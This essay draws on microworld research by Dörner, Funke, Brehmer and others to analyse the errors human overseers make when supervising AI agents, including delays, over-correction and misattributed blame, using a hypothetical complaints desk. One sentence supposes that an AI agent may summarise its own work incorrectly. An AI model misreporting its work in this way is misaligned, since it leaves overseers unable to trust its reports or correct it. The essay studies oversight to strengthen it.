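# What Microworld Experiments Imply for Human Supervision of Opaque, Adaptive AI Systems

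## Microworlds and the overseer's task

A microworld is a computer simulation of a changing system that people try to control in an experiment. The system may be a town, a factory, a forest fire or a supply chain. A participant reads its current state from a screen, changes some settings, lets simulated time pass and sees what happened. The program records every decision, so a psychologist can trace step by step how someone lost control. The psychologist can also give the next participant the same system in the same starting state.

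Tailorshop, a simulated shirt factory with 24 variables, is probably the most widely used microworld in this field. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* describes a task in which participants run the factory for a simulated year, making monthly decisions about such things as shirt prices, the number of employees and wages. These decisions affect sales, production and staff motivation, and the aim is to make the firm richer and more profitable. *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018) lists other microworlds in which people act as a mayor, power plant operator, fire crew chief or air traffic controller.

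Since the 1970s, microworld experiments have shown that people make recurring errors with delays, side effects and quantities that build up. These errors are newly relevant because firms now hand whole processes to AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little step-by-step instruction. A person, the overseer, watches and is responsible for stepping in when needed. The AI system is opaque (the overseer cannot see its inner workings or some of its variables) and adaptive (its behaviour changes with experience, updates or its surroundings). Whether the microworld findings apply to the overseer's task depends on how similar that task is to the experimental ones.

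### Why psychologists built them

Dietrich Dörner, the German psychologist who pioneered the method in the mid-1970s, explained it somewhat mischievously in 1982/83. He said that most people who write to newspapers about complex political problems believe they could do much better if given the chance. His group gave people that chance by putting them in charge of a simulated developing country called Tanaland and a simulated small town called Lohhausen.

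Researchers also had a scientific motive for using microworlds. Intelligence tests predicted poorly how people cope with everyday problems, and standard laboratory puzzles, such as moving discs between pegs, change only when the solver acts. Researchers hoped microworlds would offer a middle way between laboratory tasks that were too narrow and field studies they could not control.

*Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement* (Funke, 2001) traces the field to two roots. Dörner built rich scenarios, with more than 2,000 variables in the case of Lohhausen, to see how planning, judgement and emotion hold up under overload. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent used very small systems, among them a sugar factory that ran on a simple equation, to study memory and what people can learn without being able to put it into words. In most of the rich scenarios nobody can calculate the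 best possible policy, so, as *Dealing with Dynamic Systems* (Funke, 1992) pointed out, researchers were never quite sure whether one participant had done better than another. Small systems solve that problem, but *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) criticises some of the modern miniature tests because people can master them with a single strategy, which leaves out most of what made complex problems worth studying.

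### What makes them hard

Dörner and Funke name five typical attributes of a complex system. Funke's earlier paper folds two of them together, since "complexity" had never had a clear definition apart from the links between variables. That leaves four features:

- Many linked variables. A change in one place spreads to others, so a person has to work out what causes what and anticipate side effects, the unintended consequences of an action on a part of the system the person was not attending to.
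- Change without intervention. The system moves on while the person is thinking, and a decision has to fit the state it will be in later.
- Hidden variables. Often only symptoms are visible, and the person has to go looking for information and infer the rest.
- Conflicting goals. The factory manager wants low costs and has to pay good wages to keep good workers.

Funke observes that the links between variables and the changes that happen without intervention belong to the system itself, while the experimenter chooses how much to hide and which goals the person must pursue. A firm that runs AI agents is partly in the experimenter's position. It can show its overseer more or set fewer goals at once, but the process will still have side effects and change on its own.

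Two equations are enough to produce much of the difficulty. In an example Funke uses, the participant sets two inputs, A and B, and watches two outputs, Y and Z:

Y(next period) = 2 × A

Z(next period) = 3 × A − 2 × B + 0.5 × Y + 0.9 × Z

The participant never sees these rules. Suppose every variable starts at zero, and the participant sets A to 10 for one period and then returns it to zero. In the next period, Y is 20 and Z is 30. One period later, Y is back to zero, but Z has risen to 37, because it keeps nine tenths of its old value and adds half of the earlier Y. Z then falls slowly, to 33.3 and then to about 30, without further intervention. A participant who saw Z rise from 30 to 37 just after switching A off could reasonably conclude that lowering A raises Z, when in fact it lowers Z.

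### The overseer's job

Long before AI agents existed, engineers called the overseer's work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan and Hennessy had power plants, aircraft and factory robots in mind. The supervisor repeats a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments happen at short intervals, and learning happens at longer ones.

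The report also explains why a supervisor cannot watch everything. The system is complex and acts partly on its own, so no one can follow all its events at once, and even a supervisor who had all the information might be unable to weigh it. Supervisors therefore depend on summaries. The cycle has proved durable. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) reworks it for software developers who supervise coding agents, adding a stage of waiting, among other things.

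The overseer of an AI agent may approve a plan, confirm a single transaction, monitor a stream of activity, inspect the finished work or investigate an incident. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) stresses that each position comes with different information and a different workload. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an approval screen that shows a plain-language summary of the proposed action, the reasons for it and how easily someone could undo it, with a choice to approve, reject or modify it. Someone watching thousands of cases a day gets totals and averages instead, and has coarser remedies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, revoking access to a tool and rolling back actions that have not yet taken full effect.

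In a hypothetical example, a firm sells household appliances online and uses AI agents to settle customer complaints. The agents read each complaint, decide on a refund, a replacement or a refusal, and write back. One person oversees them. Every morning a screen shows how many complaints came in the day before, how many the agents settled, how many are still open, the total refunded, and the average customer rating. The overseer can change the refund limit, rewrite the agents' instructions, send some kinds of complaint to human staff, or pause the whole operation. The screen does not show why an agent refused a particular customer, or how many customers have quietly stopped buying.

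### Stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops

Four ideas from the study of dynamic systems describe what the overseer is looking at.

A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains, such as the number of open complaints. Flows are the rates at which a stock fills and empties. If 400 complaints arrive every day and the agents settle 380, the number of open complaints grows by 20 a day, or 600 in a month, even though both flows stay constant.

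A feedback delay is the time between an action and its visible effect. If the overseer lowers the refund limit on Monday, refund spending falls on Tuesday, but the resulting loss of customers may not show up in the sales figures until spring.

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that comes back to where it began. Some loops steady a system, as when a growing backlog leads the firm to start more agents, which shrink the backlog. Others amplify the original change. If the overseer tells the agents to close cases faster, they settle some badly, those customers complain again, and the extra complaints give the overseer a reason to demand still more speed.

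### From the laboratory to the complaints desk

Applying microworld findings to AI oversight relies on an argument by analogy. People make certain errors in microworlds because of the features of the task rather than the cover story about shirts or towns. AI-run processes have the same features, so their overseers should be prone to the same errors.

On paper, the overseer's task closely resembles a microworld. The refund limit affects spending, repeat complaints and future sales at once. Complaints arrive and agents answer them while the overseer is asleep. Keeping settlements cheap conflicts with keeping customers content. The task also has hidden variables, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) names limited understanding of how agents reason as an obstacle to overseeing them.

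Some experimental evidence supports the claim that task features cause the trouble. In the 1992 article, Funke varied one feature at a time in a small system of fictitious creatures from a distant planet, with eight men in each group. He scored how far the men ended from a target, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. The average score was 2.39 with no side effects in the system, 2.86 with one, and 4.72 with two. Variables that changed by themselves also hurt control, but only when there were two of them. The groups were tiny, and the results show only that these features make control harder, not that they produce a particular error. The early evidence from the rich scenarios needs even more caution. Funke noted in *Solving Complex Problems* (1991) that nobody had replicated the famous Lohhausen study.

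Even if the features do cause the errors, the analogy could fail at three points.

Microworld participants control the system, whereas overseers mostly watch. Funke and Müller tested this difference with 32 students. Half explored the creature system by intervening in it, while each of the others watched the data that one of these students had generated. Everyone then had to bring the system to a target. The students who had intervened controlled it better, but those who had watched seemed to know more about its structure when they drew a causal diagram. The experimenters also asked half the students in each condition to predict the system's next state. These students scored 1.02 on knowledge of the structure, compared with 0.57 for the rest.

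If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, the complaints overseer could explain the process quite well and still handle it badly when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the operator's remaining job as monitoring the machine and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises human factors research as finding that people in monitoring roles detect failures later and need time to reconstruct what is going on before they can intervene. Watching therefore gives little protection, though it probably changes the mix of errors, since an overseer who seldom intervenes has few chances to over-correct but many to miss a slow decline.

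The contrast is also less stark than it sounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic which suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often than less experienced users do, and also interrupt them more often.

The state of a microworld changes constantly, but its rules usually stay fixed. In the two-equation example, Z keeps nine tenths of its value every period, so what the participant has learned stays true. At the complaints desk, by contrast, the developer may replace the underlying AI model overnight, or customers may discover which wording gets a refund. The overseer's mental model, the working idea of how the system behaves and why, can then go out of date without warning. The agents' work is also hard to measure. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points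 out that Sheridan built his framework for physical systems with clear ground truth. The overseer has no equivalent of a boiler's pressure gauge to show whether the agents treated a customer fairly.

Both points suggest that microworlds understate the difficulty, but adaptation could also help. A simulated town carries out a foolish order exactly as given, while an AI agent may question it first. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's coding agent pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Such questions might prevent some of the mistakes that ruin microworlds.

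Much of the research uses novices, often university students, who meet the system for the first time and leave after a few hours. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that this practice is very hard to justify in studies of decision making, and that only experienced operators will show real supervisory behaviour. The little evidence on experience is mixed. Funke's 1991 review describes a study by Reither that compared 12 development-aid workers who had six to eight years in the field with 12 who were about to leave on their first mission. Working in groups of three, they tried to improve life in a simulated region. The newcomers thought in single chains of cause and effect and tended to overlook side effects. The veterans did better in this respect, but they could not stabilise the population either, and they pressed on to conclusions whatever the circumstances. The study had only four groups on each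 side, and the veterans were experienced in aid work but not in the simulation. Still, it gives no reason to assume that experience removes every error.

The most direct test of the analogy would put an AI agent in charge of a microworld, ask people to supervise it, and compare them with people who run the same microworld by hand. The researchers would know the equations, so they could tell exactly what each person had misread. They could replace the agent's model halfway through to see how an unannounced update affects supervision, and they could recruit working supervisors instead of students. If the same errors appeared in both groups and persisted through weeks of practice, the analogy would be much stronger. If professional overseers with ordinary screens read a growing backlog correctly, the analogy would fail for that error, regardless of the results for other errors.

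Firms can also gather evidence while overseers do their regular work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes mixing known-bad outputs into those that overseers are asked to approve and counting how many they catch. The complaints firm could run a slower version with a set of dummy cases, raising the share of wrongful refusals a little each week and recording the day the overseer notices.

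## Errors made by people running simulated towns and regions

Dörner's best-known evidence comes from Tanaland, a simulated African region, and Lohhausen, a simulated town in central Europe. In both, participants had almost dictatorial power for ten simulated years. Neither place did well, though Dörner, in *The Logic of Failure* (*Die Logik des Misslingens*), called Lohhausen's fate "not quite so lamentable" as Tanaland's.

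### Famine in Tanaland

The people of Tanaland live by farming and herding. Participants had to improve these people's well-being and decide for themselves what that meant. *Sim City* (2022), a blog post about Dörner's book, lists some of the measures participants could order: fertilising fields and orchards, irrigating land, building dams, roads and power plants, and improving medical care. At six planning sessions, they could order as many measures as they liked, see how earlier measures had turned out, and cancel or change them.

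Most participants improved the food supply and medical care. Another summary of the book, *The Logic of Failure* (2011), reports that fertiliser raised the harvests, families had more children, people lived longer, and everything went well for three sessions. Then famine broke out, typically in the 88th month. The farming population fell below its starting level, the herds died off, and most participants ended up with a wasteland. One participant finished with a stable population that lived much better than before.

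The measures had worked as participants wanted, and the famine was a side effect of that success. A growing population adds more people each year than the year before, while Tanaland's harvests grew by a roughly constant amount. An example with invented figures shows why this is easy to miss. Suppose the region has 700 people and can feed 1,000, better farming feeds another 60 each year, and the population grows by 10% a year. The region starts with spare food for 300 people and still has enough for about 250 after three years. After seven years it has spare food for only 56, and a year later it has about 20 more people than it can feed.

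Other participants ran out of groundwater, or let their herds grow until the cattle starved. Participants could get figures on water and soil by asking, but most never asked. Similarly, the complaints overseer's morning screen leaves out customers who have stopped buying without complaining, though the firm's sales records probably contain them.

Dörner's team designed the simulation so that most people would fail. The number of famines is therefore weak evidence of how often people mismanage real systems. The way participants failed is more informative, especially since they could have found the warning signs.

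### What separated good mayors from poor ones

Forty-eight people each took a turn as mayor of Lohhausen (called Greenvale in the English edition of Dörner's book), and their only instruction was to make sure the town prospered. Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, describes eight two-hour sessions, too few for anyone to take in all of the simulation's variables. The mayors could change taxes, housing policy, working conditions and leisure facilities, among other things, and they controlled hiring at the town-owned watch factory, the largest employer.

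The mayors worked through an experimenter, who looked up the answers to their questions and entered their decisions into the computer. The opening briefing mixed serious problems with trivial ones: many young people had no work, transport links were poor, and the swimming pool needed new tiles.

In the lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, Dörner (1983) compared the most and least successful mayors. The successful mayors made more decisions overall and more in support of each aim. For example, they might combine building and financing measures to relieve the housing shortage. The unsuccessful mayors tended to make isolated decisions. Successful mayors also stayed with a topic for longer and came back to it, while unsuccessful ones jumped from topic to topic or became absorbed in details.

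Successful and unsuccessful mayors asked similar questions at the start. Later the successful mayors asked fewer but more detailed questions, and they often repeated the answers in their own words. They also asked "why" and tested their hypotheses more often, according to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), another blog post on the book. For example, a mayor who hears that the watch factory is losing money can ask how much it has lost, or ask why and then check whether the suspected cause is real. The successful mayors also adjusted decisions that didn't have the expected effect.

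This comparison of the best and worst mayors can't establish what makes a good manager. It leaves out everyone in the middle, so the contrast looks sharper than it was across all 48 mayors. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a mayor whose town is collapsing has good reason to jump between topics. Buchner raises a similar problem with another Lohhausen finding, that self-confident mayors did better. The researchers measured self-confidence after the task, when the mayors already knew how they had done. The mayors also had to work through an experimenter, which may have favoured confident people.

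Experience seems to help somewhat. *The Logic of Failure* (2011) reports that 15 senior managers from large firms did better on every measure than 15 students. Dörner's team could not tell whether talent or practice explained the difference. *The Logic of Failure* (2018), a chemistry teacher's post on the same book, points out that many experienced people also failed badly.

### The main errors

In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, Dörner and Güss (2022) give detailed examples of the errors they saw people make in three simulations. In MORO, participants spend up to 20 simulated years trying to improve the lives of about 500 semi-nomads at the edge of the Sahara. In CHOCO FINE, they manage a chocolate company in Vienna, and in WINFIRE, they fight forest fires.

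One common error is to work on the most conspicuous problem and drop it as soon as a more conspicuous one appears. Dörner compares people who do this to a repair service and traces the error to goals they never make precise, such as making a town "more liveable". "Keep the customers happy" is also imprecise, so the complaints overseer can't use it to decide which problem matters most.

People also ignore side effects. One MORO team learned that water was short and that tsetse flies, which are dangerous to cattle, were increasing. It immediately drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray insecticide. The herd grew, ate all the grass and destroyed the vegetation, which did not recover.

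Another team thought ahead but left out several factors. It reasoned that a herd of 1,000 cattle growing by 25% a year would produce 250 animals, more than enough if the people slaughtered 150, so it sold the rest of the herd. The team had overlooked that young cattle do not breed, that sleeping sickness kills some of the animals, and that a growing population eats more beef. It later had to spend a lot of money rebuilding the herd to the necessary 2,800 or so.

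People can get absorbed in a small part of the problem and feel that they are being diligent. One Tanaland participant decided that the region needed irrigation and became fixated on building the system. Some MORO groups had three hours to manage 24 simulated months and spent the first 90 minutes collecting information without making any decisions. Dörner and Güss suggest that people in an unfamiliar situation like taking notes and making calculations because they know how to do it.

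Dörner and Güss use the term "ballistic action" for acting without checking the results, since nobody can steer a cannonball after firing it. One MORO team paid nutrition specialists to change the population's eating habits. The campaign worked and people ate less beef, so the team could have sold more cattle, but it had moved on to other problems and never checked. Another team checked but misread the result. After spraying against tsetse flies, it found about 30,500 hives, up from 30,000, and stopped spraying because nothing seemed to have changed. The spraying had been keeping the number of flies down, and when it stopped, the flies multiplied, with catastrophic results for the cattle.

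Past success can make people rigid. A CHOCO FINE team correctly traced poor sales to a lack of orders and fixed the problem. When sales of one product fell again later, the team repeated its earlier measures without investigating. The measures failed because this time the company had too few sales representatives.

When things went badly, some participants blamed the people they were supposed to be helping. In his lecture, Dörner describes participants who responded to falling factory output by threatening to execute workers for "sabotage" or by dismissing many of them as punishment. One responded to news of a famine by saying that people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Others started missing appointments or handed problems they could not solve to another authority. Poor performers reacted with aggression or flight significantly more often than good ones.

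### Twenty-four errors and a theory about their causes

Dörner and Güss sort 24 errors into six steps of problem solving: four in identifying the problem, two in defining goals, three in gathering information, six in thinking about causes and predicting what will happen, seven in planning and acting, and two in evaluating the outcome. The observations come from 75 German and Austrian managers on training courses and 649 students, most of whom played only WINFIRE. The researchers took notes much as an ethnographer would, and describe each error through one example.

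Dörner and Güss explain the errors with a theory that links thinking to emotion and motivation. People need to feel competent, to feel certain about what will happen, and to belong to a group. The theory pictures these needs as three tanks. An unexpected event drains the certainty tank, and a failure drains the competence tank. As competence falls, the person becomes agitated and thinks faster but more crudely. The person then tries to feel able to cope again, for example by taking bold action, working only on a manageable part of the problem, or ignoring contrary evidence. This brings immediate relief but makes the original problem worse.

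From this, Dörner and Güss conclude that motivation and emotion, rather than limits on thinking, are the main causes. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they inferred the motives from what people did and said, and did not measure how competent anyone felt. The theory also explains very different behaviors with the same motive. It uses the need to feel competent to explain why one team puts off every decision and why another considers scrapping milk chocolate after a slight fall in sales. Without a separate measure of the motive, nobody could have predicted which would happen.

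In 1983 Dörner put more weight on ordinary mental limits, observing that people can take in only a little new information at a time. The two explanations suggest different remedies for a firm with an overseer. A simpler screen should help if mental limits are the main problem, but if the overseer is protecting a feeling of competence, it may matter more that the firm doesn't punish anyone for admitting confusion. Both explanations could be true, and the microworld observations don't show which matters more.

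### Dörner's reading of Chernobyl

Dörner believed that the same errors helped cause the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, and one part of his book is titled "Chernobyl in Tanaland". According to Dörner and Güss, the operators had to reduce the reactor to 25% of its capacity for some tests. They did this by hand instead of leaving it to the automatic system, and accidentally let output fall below 10%. The reactor becomes highly unstable at such low output and should never run below 20%. The operators went ahead with the tests anyway, partly because they had a deadline and probably also because they had broken safety rules before without harm.

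Chernobyl is closer to AI oversight than Tanaland in one way, because the operators worked with an automatic system and took over from it. But it is weaker evidence about human error. Dörner regarded the immediate causes as entirely psychological and others have blamed the reactor's unusual design, but both played an important part. Dörner and Güss also warn that people who work backwards from a disaster find mistakes too easily because they know the outcome. They chose microworlds partly to avoid this problem, but their warning also applies to their own account of Chernobyl.

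### From simulated towns to the complaints desk

The table shows how seven of the errors might appear in the overseer of the complaint-handling agents. Both right-hand columns are inference, and the last lists places where a firm could look for signs of each error.

| Error in the simulations | Possible form at the complaints desk (inference) | Possible sign in the firm's records (inference) |
|---|---|---|
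| Repairing whatever is most visible | The overseer rewrites the agents' instructions after every angry review and forgets the slower rise in repeat complaints. | Instruction changes follow individual reviews, and few address the same problem twice. |
| Ignoring side effects | The overseer lowers the refund limit to save money, and customers leave. | The reasons noted for the change mention only refund spending. |
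| Getting absorbed in a small part | The overseer spends days polishing the agents' apologies while wrongful refusals increase. | Most of the overseer's edits concern wording. |
| Acting without checking results | The overseer sends warranty cases to human staff and never finds out whether they handle them better. | Nobody opens the warranty figures after the change. |
| Treating "no change" as "no effect" | The overseer removes a fraud check because the number of false claims has stayed level. | False claims rise in the weeks after the removal. |
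| Rigid use of past methods | The overseer starts more agents whenever the backlog grows, even when a faulty product is causing the complaints. | The same remedy follows backlogs with different causes. |
| Blaming others | The overseer puts bad ratings down to unreasonable customers and stops reading their messages. | The overseer opens fewer cases as ratings fall. |

The research does not show which row should worry a firm most. Dörner and Güss say they did not study which errors are more common in which situations or among which people. They do cite an earlier WINFIRE study, by Güss and two colleagues, that counted errors and found that they became less common over time and predicted how badly people did.

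Fifteen of the 24 errors belong to the first four steps, before anyone acts, and these seem the most likely to carry over from running a system to overseeing one. One CHOCO FINE team, for example, discussed the market leader at length without noticing that another competitor had overtaken it, although a chart on the marketing screen showed this clearly. An overseer could miss a trend on the morning screen in the same way, without making any decisions. Someone who seldom intervenes should make fewer errors in planning and acting, but each one stays in effect longer.

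People supervising an AI agent probably also make errors that are not among the 24 listed. In Lohhausen and MORO, the experimenter gave participants figures from the simulation. An AI agent may summarise its own work incorrectly, and the list does not include believing a mistaken report.

A firm also can't mark its overseer's work from the list alone. Dörner and Güss caution that behaviour such as sticking to a familiar method is an error only in some situations. For example, starting more agents may be the right response to the next backlog. The signs in the table are therefore reasons to look at a case more closely, not proof that the overseer was wrong.

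Teaching people about complex systems may not help much either. Before they took over Lohhausen, some participants learned concepts such as feedback and critical variables, and others learned a procedure for making decisions. A control group received vague lessons in creative thinking. The first two groups found their training moderately helpful, but *The Logic of Failure* (2018) reports that they governed no better than the control group and had only become better at talking about the problems.

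In a newer experiment by Hermida and Güss, which Dörner and Güss describe briefly, participants who received a short explanation of a list of errors did better than an untrained group in both WINFIRE and CHOCO FINE. Concrete mistakes may be easier to learn from than general concepts, but this experiment differs from the Lohhausen one in too many ways to settle that. A firm that trains its overseer should judge the training by the overseer's later decisions, because the Lohhausen trainees were wrong about how much theirs had helped.

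## Delayed outcomes, over-correction and misplaced blame

Many of Dörner's participants never checked what their decisions had done. An overseer who checks every morning can still make mistakes if the figures are out of date. Brehmer (1989) points out in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems* that in some industrial processes the effects of an action may not become apparent until hours later. At the complaints desk, this can take weeks. During the delay, the overseer may keep correcting an error that no longer exists, or blame the wrong part of the process for it.

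### How delay turns a correction into an oscillation

Suppose the best refund limit for the complaints firm is $100, but the agents have been using a limit of $140. The overseer doesn't know the best limit, but each week uses the ratings and spending figures to estimate how far off the current one is, and moves it by half that amount. If the figures are up to date, the limit falls to $120, then $110, then $105, and settles close to $100.

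Now suppose the figures are three weeks old. For four weeks in a row they show that the limit is $40 too high, so the overseer cuts it by $20 each week. The second cut brings it to the right level, $100, but the figures don't show this yet, so the overseer makes two more cuts and ends up at $60.

A short equation describes this behaviour:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here x is the error, the gap between the current limit and the best one. The strength of correction, k, is the share of the reported error that the overseer removes each week, and d is the delay in weeks. The table shows the refund limit over time with k = 0.5 and two delays.

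| Week | Limit with figures one week old (d = 1) | Limit with figures three weeks old (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 | $140 |
| 2 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | $90 | $60 |
| 6 | $100 | $50 |
| 9 | $101 | $105 |
| 12 | $99 | $160 |
| 19 | $100 | $29 |

The overseer follows the same policy in both cases. With a one-week delay, the limit dips to $90 and then settles. With a three-week delay, it swings to $50, then $160, then $29, and each swing is larger than the last.

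The error dies away only if k is positive and smaller than 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)), with the angle in radians. Matsunaga states this condition in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* and credits it to Kuruklis and to Levin and May (*A note on difference-delay equations*, 1976). The upper limit on k is 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-week delay, about 0.62 with two weeks and about 0.45 with three. Correcting half the reported error each week is therefore safe with a one-week delay but too strong with a three-week delay. With a ten-week delay, the overseer could safely remove only about 15% of the reported error each week.

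The overseer can reduce or avoid over-correction in two simple ways. The first is to make smaller corrections. With the three-week delay, removing a fifth of the reported error each week takes the limit down to about $92 and then back towards $100. The second is to halve the reported error, then wait until the figures reflect the change before adjusting the limit again. The limit then goes from $140 to $120, $110 and $105 at four-week intervals, with no overshoot. Both methods require the overseer to be patient while the screen still shows a problem.

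The calculation simplifies real oversight by assuming that the overseer follows a fixed equation, the figures contain no noise and the best limit never moves. It still shows that delay is enough to cause growing swings, even when every correction is moderate and in the right direction according to the latest figures. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) found a similar failure to allow for earlier actions among people ordering stock in a simulated supply chain.

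### How people handle delay

Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, spent years studying delay with simulated forest fires. Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three kinds:

- Dead time is the interval before the system starts to respond. At the complaints desk, a new refund limit might wait for the next software update.
- A time constant is the time a decision needs to take effect. The agents may have to work through cases that they opened under the old limit.
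- An information delay is the time before the decision maker hears about the effect. Sales figures may come out only once a month.

In each case, the overseer changes something and sees nothing happen for a while, so telling the delays apart takes extra knowledge of the process.

In Brehmer's early experiments, people playing a fire chief coped with the time fire crews needed to travel and put out a fire by learning to respond rapidly and massively. They had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest in *Achieving what cannot be done* that the difference arises because people can watch a crew travelling but have to infer the other delays.

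Brehmer and Nählinder then examined whether people had really learned the travel times. Ten students fought 28 fires on a map of 324 squares, using eight crews. Some fires started so close to a crew that one crew was enough. Others started further away and would spread to four squares before help arrived. The students sent an average of 3.2 crews to the near fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They also lost 5.7 squares to the distant fires. Correct orders from the starting positions would have lost four, so the students probably sent the crews to the wrong places. Before each fire broke out, they had moved most of their crews. When a second experiment prevented this, students no longer distinguished between fires that needed different numbers of crews.

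Brehmer and Elg made the task easier and gave people much more help. They told 46 students that every fire needed either one crew or two, and asked only for their first orders. After each of 60 practice fires, the program showed the students whether they had chosen correctly and, if they hadn't, made them watch a demonstration of the right answer. Their choices didn't change significantly over the 60 fires, and Brehmer and Elg concluded that the students had not learned the delay. The students preferred to be "better safe than sorry" and sent more crews than necessary.

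These students never received the delay as a number, so the experiment doesn't show what people do with an exact figure. But they knew that fires spread while crews travel, could see it happening, and saw the correct answer after every mistake. A firm that only warns its overseer about delay gives less help than these students had.

The fire chiefs' habit of responding rapidly and massively would also serve an overseer badly. Sending an extra crew wastes money, but it can't overshoot the goal of putting out the fire. An overseer correcting a refund limit can overshoot, because the limit can end up too low or too high, and a rapid, massive response amounts to a large k.

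Moving the crews in advance is a more useful example because it shortens the delay itself. Brehmer and Elg note that many American cities place fire stations so that crews can reach any house within a set number of minutes. The complaints firm could similarly phone a sample of customers the day after the agents settle their cases, instead of waiting for ratings and sales.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

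Delay makes it harder to tell which decision caused a result, and when there are several AI systems, the supervisor must also work out which one to correct. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval game in which two AI systems advised a human commander.

Each side had an aircraft carrier and five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player had 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft would defend the carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. Two AI advisers, DefenseAI and OffenseAI, recommended the numbers for defence and attack. Parakh and Feigh had trained both by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns through trial and error which actions earn rewards. Each adviser used information only from its own region of the map.

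Good players had to overrule the advisers at times. A player's aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes and could not fly again, so players benefited from holding some back. Sending defenders late and a few at a time was associated with higher scores, but DefenseAI tended to recommend sending them immediately and all together. OffenseAI tended to recommend attacking early, but the timing of attacks had a comparatively small effect on the score, so a player who lost usually had more to gain from correcting the defence.

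Thirty people took part, but Parakh and Feigh excluded three who had played six identical games and one who had used the interface incorrectly. The remaining 26 all played video games and were 39 or younger. After two practice games, each played six test games of varying difficulty. Half saw a confidence score beside each recommendation, but the analysis combines both groups. At the end of each game, a box showed the final score, or zero if the score was negative.

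Parakh and Feigh classified the strategy in each game, from mostly attack to mostly defence, and compared it with the same player's strategy in the next game. They counted a displayed score of zero as a bad game and anything higher as a good one. After bad games, players who had concentrated on attack made about three times as many changes of strategy as players who had concentrated on defence. Players who had divided their aircraft more evenly but sent all the defenders out together immediately made almost four times as many. After good games, the players who had concentrated on attack changed much less. These ratios are rough, because Parakh and Feigh mention no adjustment for how many games were played with each strategy.

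Heavy losses also made players more defensive. Changes of strategy after scores of −4 or worse differed significantly from changes after scores of 4 or better (p = 0.043), but the difference was not significant with cut-offs of −1 and 1 (p = 0.135).

The evidence of misplaced blame comes mainly from players who kept the same defensive strategy from one game to the next. Those who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game, but were more likely to keep attacking early after a good one. The previous result had a clear effect (p = 0.002), which remained when Parakh and Feigh included players who had made modest changes to their defence (p = 0.005). Players who switched departed from OffenseAI's usual advice and did not change their defensive timing, which mattered more. Parakh and Feigh think they may have blamed a loss on too little defence and delayed their attack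 to keep aircraft in reserve.

This is reasonable evidence that people corrected the wrong thing, but weaker evidence that they blamed the wrong adviser, because Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players did. A player could have distrusted DefenseAI and still delayed the attack because waiting felt safer. Parakh and Feigh asked players after each game whether either adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but did not analyse the answers.

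The experiment also can't show that delay caused the mistake. Every player had the same delay and the same two advisers, so there was no comparison group with immediate results or a single adviser. The delay was also only partial, because running scores stayed on the screen and players could often tell how a game was going before it ended.

The standard for calling a correction "wrong" is also uncertain. Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from the scores in these games and did not prove it was best. They took their reference sequence of advice from runs in which the AI played without a human. Once a player departed from that sequence, the game situation changed and the advisers recommended something else, so players did not all receive the same advice.

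The time pressure and the small sample are further reasons not to apply the numbers to a firm. The complaints overseer has all morning to think, but has to connect events that are weeks apart, and more than two agents might be at fault. Suppose one agent sorts complaints by type and another decides the refunds. If the sorting agent starts filing warranty claims as ordinary returns, the refund agent will refuse customers who are entitled to a repair. Ratings fall some weeks later. The refund limit is the easiest thing to change, so the overseer raises it, and the sorting agent keeps making the same mistake.

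### What an overseer needs to find the cause

A useful record would connect each outcome to the actions that preceded it. For every complaint, it would show what each agent did and when, which instructions and refund limit were in force, and what the customer did afterwards. The firm could then group ratings by the week the agents settled the case instead of the week the rating arrived.

Such a record would have stopped the growing swings in the refund limit. In week 2, the overseer saw figures indicating that the limit was $40 too high. The record would have shown that those figures came from cases settled under a $140 limit, so the overseer could have worked out that the right limit was $100 and was already in force.

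Finding the agent at fault is harder, because a record shows what came before an outcome but not necessarily what caused it. If the overseer changes the sorting instructions and the refund limit in the same week, even a perfect record cannot separate the effects of the two changes. It helps to change one thing at a time, or to apply a change to a random half of the complaints and compare the two halves.

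Parakh and Feigh recommend displays that highlight the contribution of each decision, but they have not tested one. The nearest evidence comes from an older experiment without AI agents, reported in *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993), in which people managed simulated software projects. Earlier studies had found that seeing results did not by itself improve performance. In this experiment, people who received "cognitive feedback", information meant to improve their understanding of the task, did best, followed by those who received "feedforward", guidance in advance.

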